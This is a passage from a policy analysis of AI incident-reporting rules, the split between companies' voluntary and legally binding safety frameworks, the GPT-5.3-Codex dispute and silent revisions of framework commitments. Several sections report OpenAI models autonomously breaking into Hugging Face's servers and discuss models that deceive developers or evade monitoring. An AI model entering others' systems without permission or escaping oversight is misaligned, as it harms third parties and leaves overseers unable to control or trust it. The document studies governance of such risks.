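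However, a mandatory report would have gone to officials in confidence. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its form asks only for the date, why the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. The public gets an anonymised, aggregated annual summary. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Under the state's reading of SB 53, it need not include the largest AI incidents of 2026.

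The EU's rules have a different gap. An intrusion into another company's servers looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which the Code requires signatories to report within five days even if no one is hurt. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. In October 2026 The Next Web reported that some lawyers think this exemption means the law doesn't cover tests of such models.

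That argument is strongest for a model that a company has never released, and it fails for one already on sale, even if the incident happens in an internal test. The Act also requires companies to notify the Commission about a model, often months before its release, which suggests that legislators did not mean to leave unreleased models out entirely. Still, a company deciding whether to report within five days would have a respectable legal reason not to.

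### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) also linked the request to the Hugging Face case. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for serious incidents. Constantin reports that OpenAI defines these as conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose that party's confidential information.

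This would cover the Hugging Face intrusion but not the theft of OpenAI's own weights. The company's earlier proposal for a federal law, published in June, had the opposite weakness. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reviews that proposal clause by clause. The proposal covered unauthorised access to weights but limited incident reporting to "deployed models", so it would probably have missed the models that OpenAI was still testing. Each version seems to have been written with a particular incident in mind.

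State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. He may be right, because its definition included a model acting on its own without a user's request. But the state would still have had to show that the event raised the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Compliance is hard to check because almost nothing meets the law's definition of an incident, so a developer that files no reports may be hiding incidents or may have had none. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists getting enough information on serious incidents to the government among California's remaining tasks.

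### The lesson from cyber incident reporting

US companies that suffer a cyberattack have faced this problem for longer and on a larger scale. Federal agencies set their own reporting duties for the industries they supervised. In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which was meant to create one broad duty. The Act also required the Department of Homeland Security to lead a council on reconciling the existing duties.

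The department published its findings in September 2023, in *Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting to the Federal Government*. It counted 45 federal reporting requirements in force at 22 agencies, with seven more proposed. Their deadlines varied widely. For example, banks had 36 hours to tell their regulators about a serious incident, while the SEC had just given listed companies four business days after judging an incident material.

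The department proposed a model definition of a reportable incident, a model form, and a standard deadline of 72 hours after a company reasonably believes one has occurred. It also recommended studying a single web portal for all reports. The definition would include a substantial loss of confidentiality in a company's systems, serious disruption to its business, exposure of many people's personal data, or possible disruption to other critical infrastructure. It would also include an incident still under investigation that could reasonably lead to one of these. Under that wording, the theft of an AI model's weights would almost certainly be reportable on the first day, even if no one had been injured.

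These were recommendations, and the agencies kept their own rules. CIRCIA gave companies 72 hours to report a serious incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, but neither duty could start until the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the department, finished the detailed rule. CISA's 2024 draft would have covered an estimated 316,000 organisations, and many companies objected to its breadth. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline and set a new target of May 2026. On 18 June 2026 Khan wrote that there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, four years after the law passed.

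Khan expects the same fight over AI, and thinks the definition will decide whether a regime captures real events or "collapses into noise or nothing". The states settled on a definition quickly and copied it from one another, but so far it has captured too little, and the Hugging Face case fell outside it. Noise is a smaller danger than it was for CIRCIA, because the AI rules cover few enough companies for an agency to read every report.

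### What to share and what to leave different

The definition of an incident matters most, because a company cannot send the same report to all its regulators if only one of them counts the event as an incident. A common definition should name a few events that count even if nobody is hurt: the theft of model weights, a model entering someone else's systems without permission, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. This list is easier to apply in the first hours than a test such as SB 1047's, which requires someone to judge whether catastrophe has become more likely. The definition should cover models in testing as well as those on sale. Many incidents involving models with freely downloadable weights would still go unreported because, as Khan points out, their developers cannot observe how other people run them.

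The form is easier to standardize than the deadlines. All three states ask for the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description, and the EU needs those facts too. A shared form could put them on the first page and leave the root cause and corrective measures for a later report. The states allow a developer to amend its first report when it learns more, but they should require this, because a report filed after three days will often be wrong about something.

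A single point of entry would need more legal work. California already has a confidential portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes as open to developers and the public. The simplest step would be for the other two states to accept reports through it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes its duties cumulative with those in other laws, so a report to California does not satisfy New York's law, although all three states can accept an equivalent federal report. New York may share incident reports with other governmental bodies at its discretion, while California's law allows sharing with its own legislature and governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". It is unclear whether that phrase includes another state's agency, and it is hard to read it as including the AI Office. A shared portal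 would need explicit permission to send each report to every authority on the list, and rules on who could read it.

Deadlines can differ without doing much harm, since a company can meet the shortest and be early for the rest. It makes sense to set them by severity, with 24 hours when lives are in danger, 72 hours for a theft or an intrusion, and a few weeks for the full explanation. The clock should start at the same point everywhere, and reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is the best candidate, because it leaves a company less room to delay a report by prolonging its investigation.

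## How voluntary safety promises become legally binding

The states set the rules for reporting incidents, but they let each large developer decide most of what its safety framework promises about testing and protecting its models. A state attorney general can seek a fine if the developer breaks one of those promises or misleads people about them. Developers therefore have a reason to put fewer promises in writing. OpenAI and Anthropic now each keep two frameworks, one for the law and one for the company's own standards.

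### How well companies kept earlier pledges

Before 2026, a company that broke a safety pledge risked little more than its reputation. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) applied a detailed rubric to the public disclosures of 16 companies to score them on the eight promises they had made to the White House in 2023. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company with excellent security that it never described would also have scored zero, so the low scores may reflect secrecy as much as broken promises.

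The promise to publish a safety framework is the easiest part of the Seoul pledge to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers that had published one by late 2025, including ten of the 16 companies that originally signed in Seoul. Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The grades measure how thorough the frameworks are, not whether the companies follow them.

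In 2025 xAI, which develops the Grok models, set a limit in its safety framework based on MASK, a test of how often a model lies. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI would not release a model that lied more than 50% of the time. A week later it departed from the framework by releasing Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Outsiders objected, but no regulator had the power to decide whether the framework allowed that exception.

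### How the law turns a promise into a duty

SB 53 lets California's attorney general take that question to court. The law lists the topics a framework must cover, but *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) points out that it does not specify the standards or methods. Each company chooses its own, and the law then requires the company to follow them. When the company releases a model, it must also publish a summary of the steps it took under the framework. A company that skipped a step can therefore be liable whether it reveals the breach or conceals it.

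Suppose a company promises in its framework that an outside evaluator will test every new model for cyberattack ability before release. If the company skips the test, it has broken its framework, even if the model turns out to be harmless. If it then claims in its system card that the test took place, it has also made a false statement. But if the company had promised outside testing only "where appropriate", the attorney general would first have to prove that testing was appropriate for this model, so few prosecutors would want to start with that case.

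Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* proposed a narrower rule that would make it illegal for a developer to lie about complying with its framework, so that enforcement would focus on deliberate misconduct. Under that rule, a developer that broke a promise and admitted it would face no penalty. SB 53 makes the admitted breach punishable too. This gives developers more reason to keep their promises, but it also gives their lawyers more reason to remove those promises from the framework.

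The duty lasts only as long as the promise stays in the framework. SB 53 allows a company to weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Nolan, in *OpenAI Mapped Its Safety Stack to the Law*, therefore overstates the risk in claiming that a company cannot edit a framework written for a statute "without legal exposure". The company is exposed if it acts against the version in force, or if its explanation for the change is misleading.

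Someone also has to notice a breach. Singer and Phillips-Robins note that California's legislators removed a requirement for outside audits from SB 53 before passing it. Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, state officials will depend on companies' reports, employees who come forward and outsiders who compare the documents.

### The incentive to promise less

No state fines a company for leaving ambitious promises out of its framework, provided the framework covers the required topics. The safest framework for a company therefore describes what it already does, in words that allow it to do otherwise. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for regulators, the section on outside experts begins "We may solicit and obtain input". OpenAI could comply with that sentence without consulting anyone about a given model.

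Lawyers are not the only source of vague wording. OpenAI's older framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), already required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm when it took its current form in April 2025, five months before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that this standard would fit any level of danger and so gives the reader almost no information. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) bases the conclusion in its title on an analysis of what the text requires and what it merely permits. For example, OpenAI's leadership can reject the safeguards that its safety advisers recommend.

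Even a precise promise can backfire if it is burdensome to keep. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe Anthropic's argument that its earlier safety policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher danger threshold, because doing so would have triggered costly safeguards or even a pause. A legal penalty for ignoring the threshold would strengthen that incentive, because the easiest way to comply would be to conclude that the model falls just short.

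### Reasons to promise more

The EU's Code of Practice requires more of its signatories than state laws do. A signatory's framework must be "state-of-the-art", so a company that repeats last year's practice may fall short. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework both as its California framework and as the public summary of its EU one, and commits in it to keeping the document state-of-the-art. Because one document serves both purposes, California may be able to enforce a European standard. But California's attorney general would have to prove what the state of the art was, and the AI Office, which receives the full framework, is in a much better position to judge that.

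Negligence law also limits how far a company can protect itself by promising little. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that voluntary standards already carry some legal force in the United States, because courts judge conduct by what was reasonable, even if common practice fell short of it. They cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat owner breached its duty of care by sending the boat out without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. A developer whose safety framework promises little could similarly lose a lawsuit if it ignored a cheap, well-known precaution. However, a negligence claim requires that someone has been harmed. Negligence law could also discourage developers from making ambitious promises, since a plaintiff might quote a developer's own policy as evidence of what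 it knew to be reasonable.

Customers and reputation probably matter less. Nolan suggests that businesses building on a model should use its transparency report when choosing a supplier, which gives developers a commercial reason to publish something useful. But those businesses care much more about the model they are buying than about whether its developer would stop training the next one. Retreating from a promise can damage a developer's reputation, but Anthropic did so in February 2026 despite the criticism.

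The legal minimum is unlikely to rise quickly. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis through June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the state proposals that became law were modest and mirrored what the industry already did, while the most demanding failed. It also says the US government's stated goal is a federal law that could preempt the states' laws. If Congress passed such a law without an equivalent penalty, the promises in companies' frameworks would be largely voluntary again.

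### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI (2026) published the Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May and said that the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Both frameworks define their highest level of cyberattack ability in the same words, so it is easy to compare what OpenAI promises in each to do when a model reaches that level.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
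|---|---|---|
| Purpose | OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law | Compliance with California's SB 53 and the EU Code |
| Highest cyber level | "Critical": the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a goal | "Tier 3": the same |
| What happens at that level | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard | No specific response; OpenAI does not deploy any model whose remaining risk is unacceptable |
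| Harm in view | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | Severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from one incident |
| Main risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control |

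The legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, covers more kinds of risk and much smaller disasters than the voluntary one, but only the voluntary one contains a promise to stop development. The legal framework allows OpenAI to approve continued development where the remaining risk is acceptable. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI must therefore stop where the risk is unacceptable, but the company does not say so. The framework's processes also apply mainly to models that OpenAI has already deployed externally, and cover internal models only in some cases, where a model might get around human oversight.

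### The promise to halt

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its Preparedness Framework required.

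Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads were paused, but others continued under the new controls. The company estimated that its expanded monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, judged the safeguards sufficient for release, and disclosed that the company had restarted the large run on 28 August. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

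Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on how one reads it. "Halt further development" sounds like a complete stop, and OpenAI stopped only part of the work. But the promise applies only until the company has "specified" adequate safeguards, and specifying them takes much less than building and testing them. OpenAI listed stricter controls in the same announcement that disclosed the risk, so it could argue that it had met the condition almost at once. If the promise had been in the Frontier Governance Framework, California's attorney general could have asked a court to decide whether OpenAI had kept it.

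The delay and the expense suggest that a promise with no penalty can still influence a company. The extent of that influence is hard to judge because the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face intrusion, which had already given OpenAI strong reasons to improve its security. OpenAI also announced in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) links the revision to Astra's results. If the revision drops the promise to halt, that alone will not violate the framework OpenAI wrote for California.

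### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic treats cyber risk in nearly the opposite way. Only its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with the law, sets tiers for that risk. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 24 February (Anthropic, 2026), removed references to cyber operations and to nuclear and radiological risks, and Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave no explanation. Earlier versions had listed cyber operations only as an ability under assessment, so removing them was a smaller change than it might seem.

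Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and its compliance framework also define catastrophe differently. The policy uses the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, while the framework uses SB 53's definition. Anthropic's risk reports must also explain why the company considers the risk of those most severe harms justified, which the state laws do not require.

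Not every developer has split its documents. When OpenAI published its second framework, Nolan listed no separate compliance document from Google DeepMind.

### Protection for ambition, or a way around enforcement

One reason to keep a voluntary document separate from the legal framework is that a company can set more ambitious goals when it cannot be fined for missing them. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals that it calls "ambitious, yet achievable", and promises to grade its own progress in public. It says explicitly that the goals are not firm commitments. If they were in the legal framework, a missed goal could look like a breach, and Anthropic would probably choose easier ones. A voluntary policy can also change as fast as the technology. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

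Nolan warns that, under this arrangement, a company can keep its ambitious language in a document it can cut at will and put only the legal minimum in the document that binds it. OpenAI's promise to halt fits this description well.

Anthropic's case is less clear. Before version 3.0, it had described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if necessary. Anthropic dropped that language in version 3.0, arguing that if one careful company paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Model Republic considers this the most important failure among the companies it examined, because current laws cannot address it. But the old promise was weaker than it looked. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had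 always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might if competitors made no similar commitments.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the change, partly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to think that an honest account of what the company would do was better than a promise it would not keep, especially as the new risk reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. Putting the old promise in the legal framework would not have preserved it, because Anthropic could still have removed it by publishing its reasons, and it published them anyway.

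Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because the law would stop companies from abandoning their transparency practices "quietly", but the law protects only partly against this when the policy is voluntary. SB 53 bans misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. If Anthropic or OpenAI falsely claimed in its voluntary policy that it already monitored its models in a certain way, California could seek a fine. But if either company sincerely promised to pause and later deleted the promise, the original statement would not have been false.

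## How safety documents come to disagree

A developer with two safety frameworks and a new system card for every model has to state the same promises in several places, and to update each place when a promise changes. Its documents can come to disagree in four ways:

- two documents define the same word differently;
- two documents set different thresholds for the same risk;
- a system card departs from the framework it should follow;
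- a new version of a framework changes a promise without telling readers.

Leading AI companies have given examples of all four. Some disagreements are deliberate and fairly harmless, as when a company uses a law's definition in the document it wrote to comply with that law. But an outsider often can't tell these from the disagreements that matter.

### One word with two definitions

OpenAI uses the phrase "severe harm" in both its frameworks, but sets a much higher threshold for it in the Preparedness Framework. A cyberattack that killed 200 people and did little other damage would be severe harm under the Frontier Governance Framework but not under the Preparedness Framework. Suppose OpenAI wrote in a system card that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is the Preparedness Framework's test. A reader who had learned the term "severe harm" from the Frontier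 Governance Framework would think the claim covered such an attack.

In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI warns that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk", but it doesn't list the terms that differ. People who start with the Preparedness Framework, which is a year older, will not see the warning.

A definition can also determine which risks a company tracks. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework because it did not fit that document's criteria, which include its definition of severe harm. A year later it added "harmful manipulation" to the Frontier Governance Framework, as the EU's Code requires. OpenAI probably hadn't changed its mind much, since it set no tiers for manipulation, called its approach "exploratory", and suggested that monitoring after release might work better than testing before it.

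The same label can also mean different things at different companies. OpenAI's Tier 2 for cyberattacks covers a model that automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. Anthropic's Tier 2 also requires the model to invent new methods, which puts it closer to OpenAI's Tier 3. A reader who compared the companies' models by tier number would underrate Anthropic's.

### One risk with two thresholds

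Anthropic sets a threshold for models that could automate AI research in both its Responsible Scaling Policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic updated the compliance framework to match on 24 July. The changelog that records this is in an appendix to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of framework revisions. For 16 days, Anthropic apparently had one threshold in its voluntary policy and another in the document that California can enforce. A new model that fell between the two would have crossed the threshold in one document but not in the other.

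The gap was short, and Anthropic gave the reason for the update. But outsiders cannot easily judge how far apart the thresholds were, because Anthropic had removed the earlier versions of the compliance framework from its site by the time Zhu collected the documents.

OpenAI's frameworks have a longer-lasting difference in how they classify AI that improves itself. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. The Frontier Governance Framework treats self-improvement as part of loss of control. To reach the top tier for that risk, a model must outperform the best human experts on most complex projects and be stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably detect it evading control. A model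 that sustained the fivefold speedup but hid nothing would therefore reach Critical under the Preparedness Framework but, on a literal reading, fall short of the Frontier Governance Framework's top tier.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

A system card is supposed to show how a company applied its framework to one model. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required.

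According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests.

For a model at that level, the Preparedness Framework requires, among other things, safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, to protect OpenAI from a model that deceives its staff or sabotages their work. In the card's introduction, OpenAI wrote that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards". Much later in the card, it acknowledged that its monitoring of internal use was not adequate for the kind of report the framework calls for. The monitoring reviewed the model's actions after they happened,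 so it could not prevent harm.

In a note explaining the difference, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but admitted that it had no robust test for it and had relied on substitutes.

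The Midas Project said OpenAI had broken its own framework and so might have violated SB 53. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It added that its Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the judgement about autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work, and that OpenAI should in any case have clarified the rule before the release. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

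The framework's text mostly supports the Midas Project. OpenAI set out the rule in a table with separate columns for risks and safeguards. The words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy appear only in the risks column, and the safeguard has no such condition. A second table calls for a misalignment report on any model with High ability in any tracked category. The framework also lists a model's inability to act autonomously among the arguments that could show it to be safe from misalignment. That suggests OpenAI should have made its case about autonomy in such a report, instead of treating low autonomy as a reason not to write one.

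OpenAI's reading has some basis, because the safeguards are meant to address the risks in the neighbouring column, and the internal risk described there does depend on autonomy. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published ten months before the dispute, interpreted the rule much as the Midas Project later did, but added "probably". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, was more certain, and wrote on X that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Model Republic, which presents the Midas Project's side of the case, names two more commentators who reached the same conclusion.

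The card's evidence about the model's autonomy is mixed. Irregular, an outside security lab, found that the model solved none of the challenges in one test of multi-stage attacks. In other tests it sometimes gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions. But a US government testing centre saw it still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI wrote that the model's performance in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". OpenAI based its argument about autonomy mainly on what the model could not do, and Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception and sabotage, cautioned that the model's growing abilities might weaken safety arguments of that kind.

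OpenAI probably departed from its framework as written. It is less clear whether it broke the law, since a court might accept that the wording was ambiguous. SB 53's exemption for honest and reasonable mistakes would not resolve this question, because it covers a company's statements, not its failure to follow its framework. OpenAI promised to make its meaning explicit in a future version of the Preparedness Framework, but Zhu's list of published versions, compiled seven months later, includes no such version. In the meantime, a reader could learn about the extra condition only from a note deep in one model's system card.

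The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that these models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked "where are the safeguards now". The intrusion meant that OpenAI could no longer rely on a lack of autonomy for its newest models, though it does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, had the same ability in February. Johnston conceded that the framework's definition of the Critical level was open to dispute, because it mentions exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether those used against Hugging Face were serious enough. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about that threshold and said that a review was under way.

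A developer can also fail to publish a system card. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google promises in its framework to run new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". Model Republic reports that when the Midas Project asked about them, Google first replied that its evaluations of the older model applied, and then that it had carried out additional ones. A week later, Google published a card for a new model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Midas Project suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on this model since its release. If Google carried out the extra tests, it may have kept its promise, but outsiders had no results to check during that week.

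### Measuring silent changes

Readers can usefully compare a system card with a framework only if the framework stays the same or they know how it has changed. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification. They warned that without changelogs, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is adapting its framework or weakening it. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, set out to measure how much the companies omit from their own accounts of revisions.

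Zhu collected the frameworks of the 12 developers that published one after the Seoul summit. Seven had published at least two versions, which gave Zhu 12 pairs of consecutive versions to compare. Zhu traced 710 commitments, including new ones, across these pairs. Zhu counted a change as material if it affected what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly the company was bound, what it would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Rewording with the same force did not count.

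Zhu then compared each material change with the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or a blog post, and put it in one of three groups:

- **Announced:** the account tells readers what changed and in which direction. Meta's changelog states that the measure for high-risk models changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- **Partly announced:** the account mentions the commitment, or the type of commitment, but not how it changed. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. It deleted the example and the dates, leaving only "historical rates", and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.
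- **Silent:** the account does not identify the change at all. OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. In the next version only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation remained, and none of the 12 items in the changelog mentions this.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. On the strict reading, partly announced changes count as silent, and on the lenient reading they do not:

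Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes = (118 + 134) ÷ 392 = 64%

Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes = 118 ÷ 392 = 30%

These figures come from only eight of the 12 pairs, because xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
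| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
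| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The strict rate is more reliable than the lenient rate. When Zhu, the only author, re-examined the 249 disputed rows, the strict rate fell from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. Zhu wrote the coding rules, used Anthropic's Claude models for the first pass and the later checks, and settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments and often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. Their agreement with Zhu on whether changes were announced, partly announced or silent was 0.59 and 0.60, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

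The rate also depends on how finely one divides the text. If a company splits one promise into three and describes the change in general terms, that can count as three silent changes instead of one. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. Even by that count, companies left a large share of their changes for readers to find. Nobody has applied the measure to other kinds of regulated document, so we can't tell whether 64% is unusually high, though investors have missed wording changes in company filings too.

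A reader who compared every numbered version would still miss some changes. Zhu found nine files that developers had replaced without changing the version number. Most of the differences were trivial, but in March 2025 Meta kept the version number 1.1 while deleting the words "match or" from the scope of its framework, which had covered models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

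Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 2.2 to 3.0, in February 2026, made 86 material changes, more than any other revision Zhu traced. The company explained at length why it had dropped its promise to pause, and its full account of the revision runs to more than 14,000 words. Even so, 58 of the changes are silent on the strict reading, and 27 on the lenient one.

The account does not mention, for example, that Anthropic had stopped promising to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also does not connect the old policy's security audits with the similar but less detailed commitment now in the Frontier Compliance Framework. The old policy had also called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power, its measure of when a model had become notably better at risky tasks, or after six months of further improvements.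 Anthropic announced that it would publish risk reports every three to six months, but did not announce that it had dropped the fourfold trigger.

Anthropic publishes more detail about its revisions than most of its competitors, including redlines for five other revisions of the policy. It called version 3.0 a "comprehensive rewrite", so a redline might have marked nearly every line and helped few readers. A list of the promises Anthropic had dropped, weakened or moved would have been more useful.

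Anthropic had already softened part of the pause promise in October 2024. In version 1.0 it committed to pause scaling, or delay deployment, whenever its abilities got ahead of its safety procedures. In version 2.0 it promised that if it could not apply the required safeguards immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision. Someone who read only the company's announcements could have believed that the original promise stayed in force until 2026.

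### Which changes companies leave out

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments across all 12 pairs, 230, or 75%, weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Companies also added 173 commitments, so the 75% does not measure how much the frameworks shrank. Counting those additions as material changes lowers the share to about 48%. Zhu counted a change as a weakening even if it also strengthened the commitment in another respect. Excluding these mixed changes lowers the original share from 75% to 70%.

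Companies were less open about changes that weakened their commitments than about changes that strengthened them. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight pairs with an account, although some of those pairs contained very few strengthenings (two in OpenAI's and four in Anthropic's version 3.0).

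On the lenient reading, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings are silent, so the gap nearly disappears. Companies therefore seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often but describe weakenings more vaguely. A reader might learn that the rules on evaluations had changed but not that they had become looser.

Zhu considers two explanations. The first draws on the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, which found that specialists in a large organisation may each see only their own part of the work. Similarly, the people who write a changelog may record the themes they had in mind and miss individual promises that changed. That would explain why changelogs are incomplete, but not why they are vaguer about weakened promises. Zhu thinks the second explanation fits this pattern better, which is that organisations present outsiders with a tidier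 picture than their practice justifies. Neither explanation requires an intent to mislead. Changelog writers may simply be proud of what they added, and Zhu draws no conclusion about their motives.

### Why a justification is not enough

SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes to a framework, and the EU's Code requires a changelog that states how and why the framework changed. A company can apparently satisfy either rule without listing each promise it changed.

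Microsoft's February 2026 framework revision is a small example. The company had promised to discuss possible improvements to the framework every six months, and it changed this to at least every twelve. The changelog entry reads "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". This identifies the subject and gives a reason, so it might well pass as a justification, but readers would not learn from it that Microsoft had halved the minimum number of discussions.

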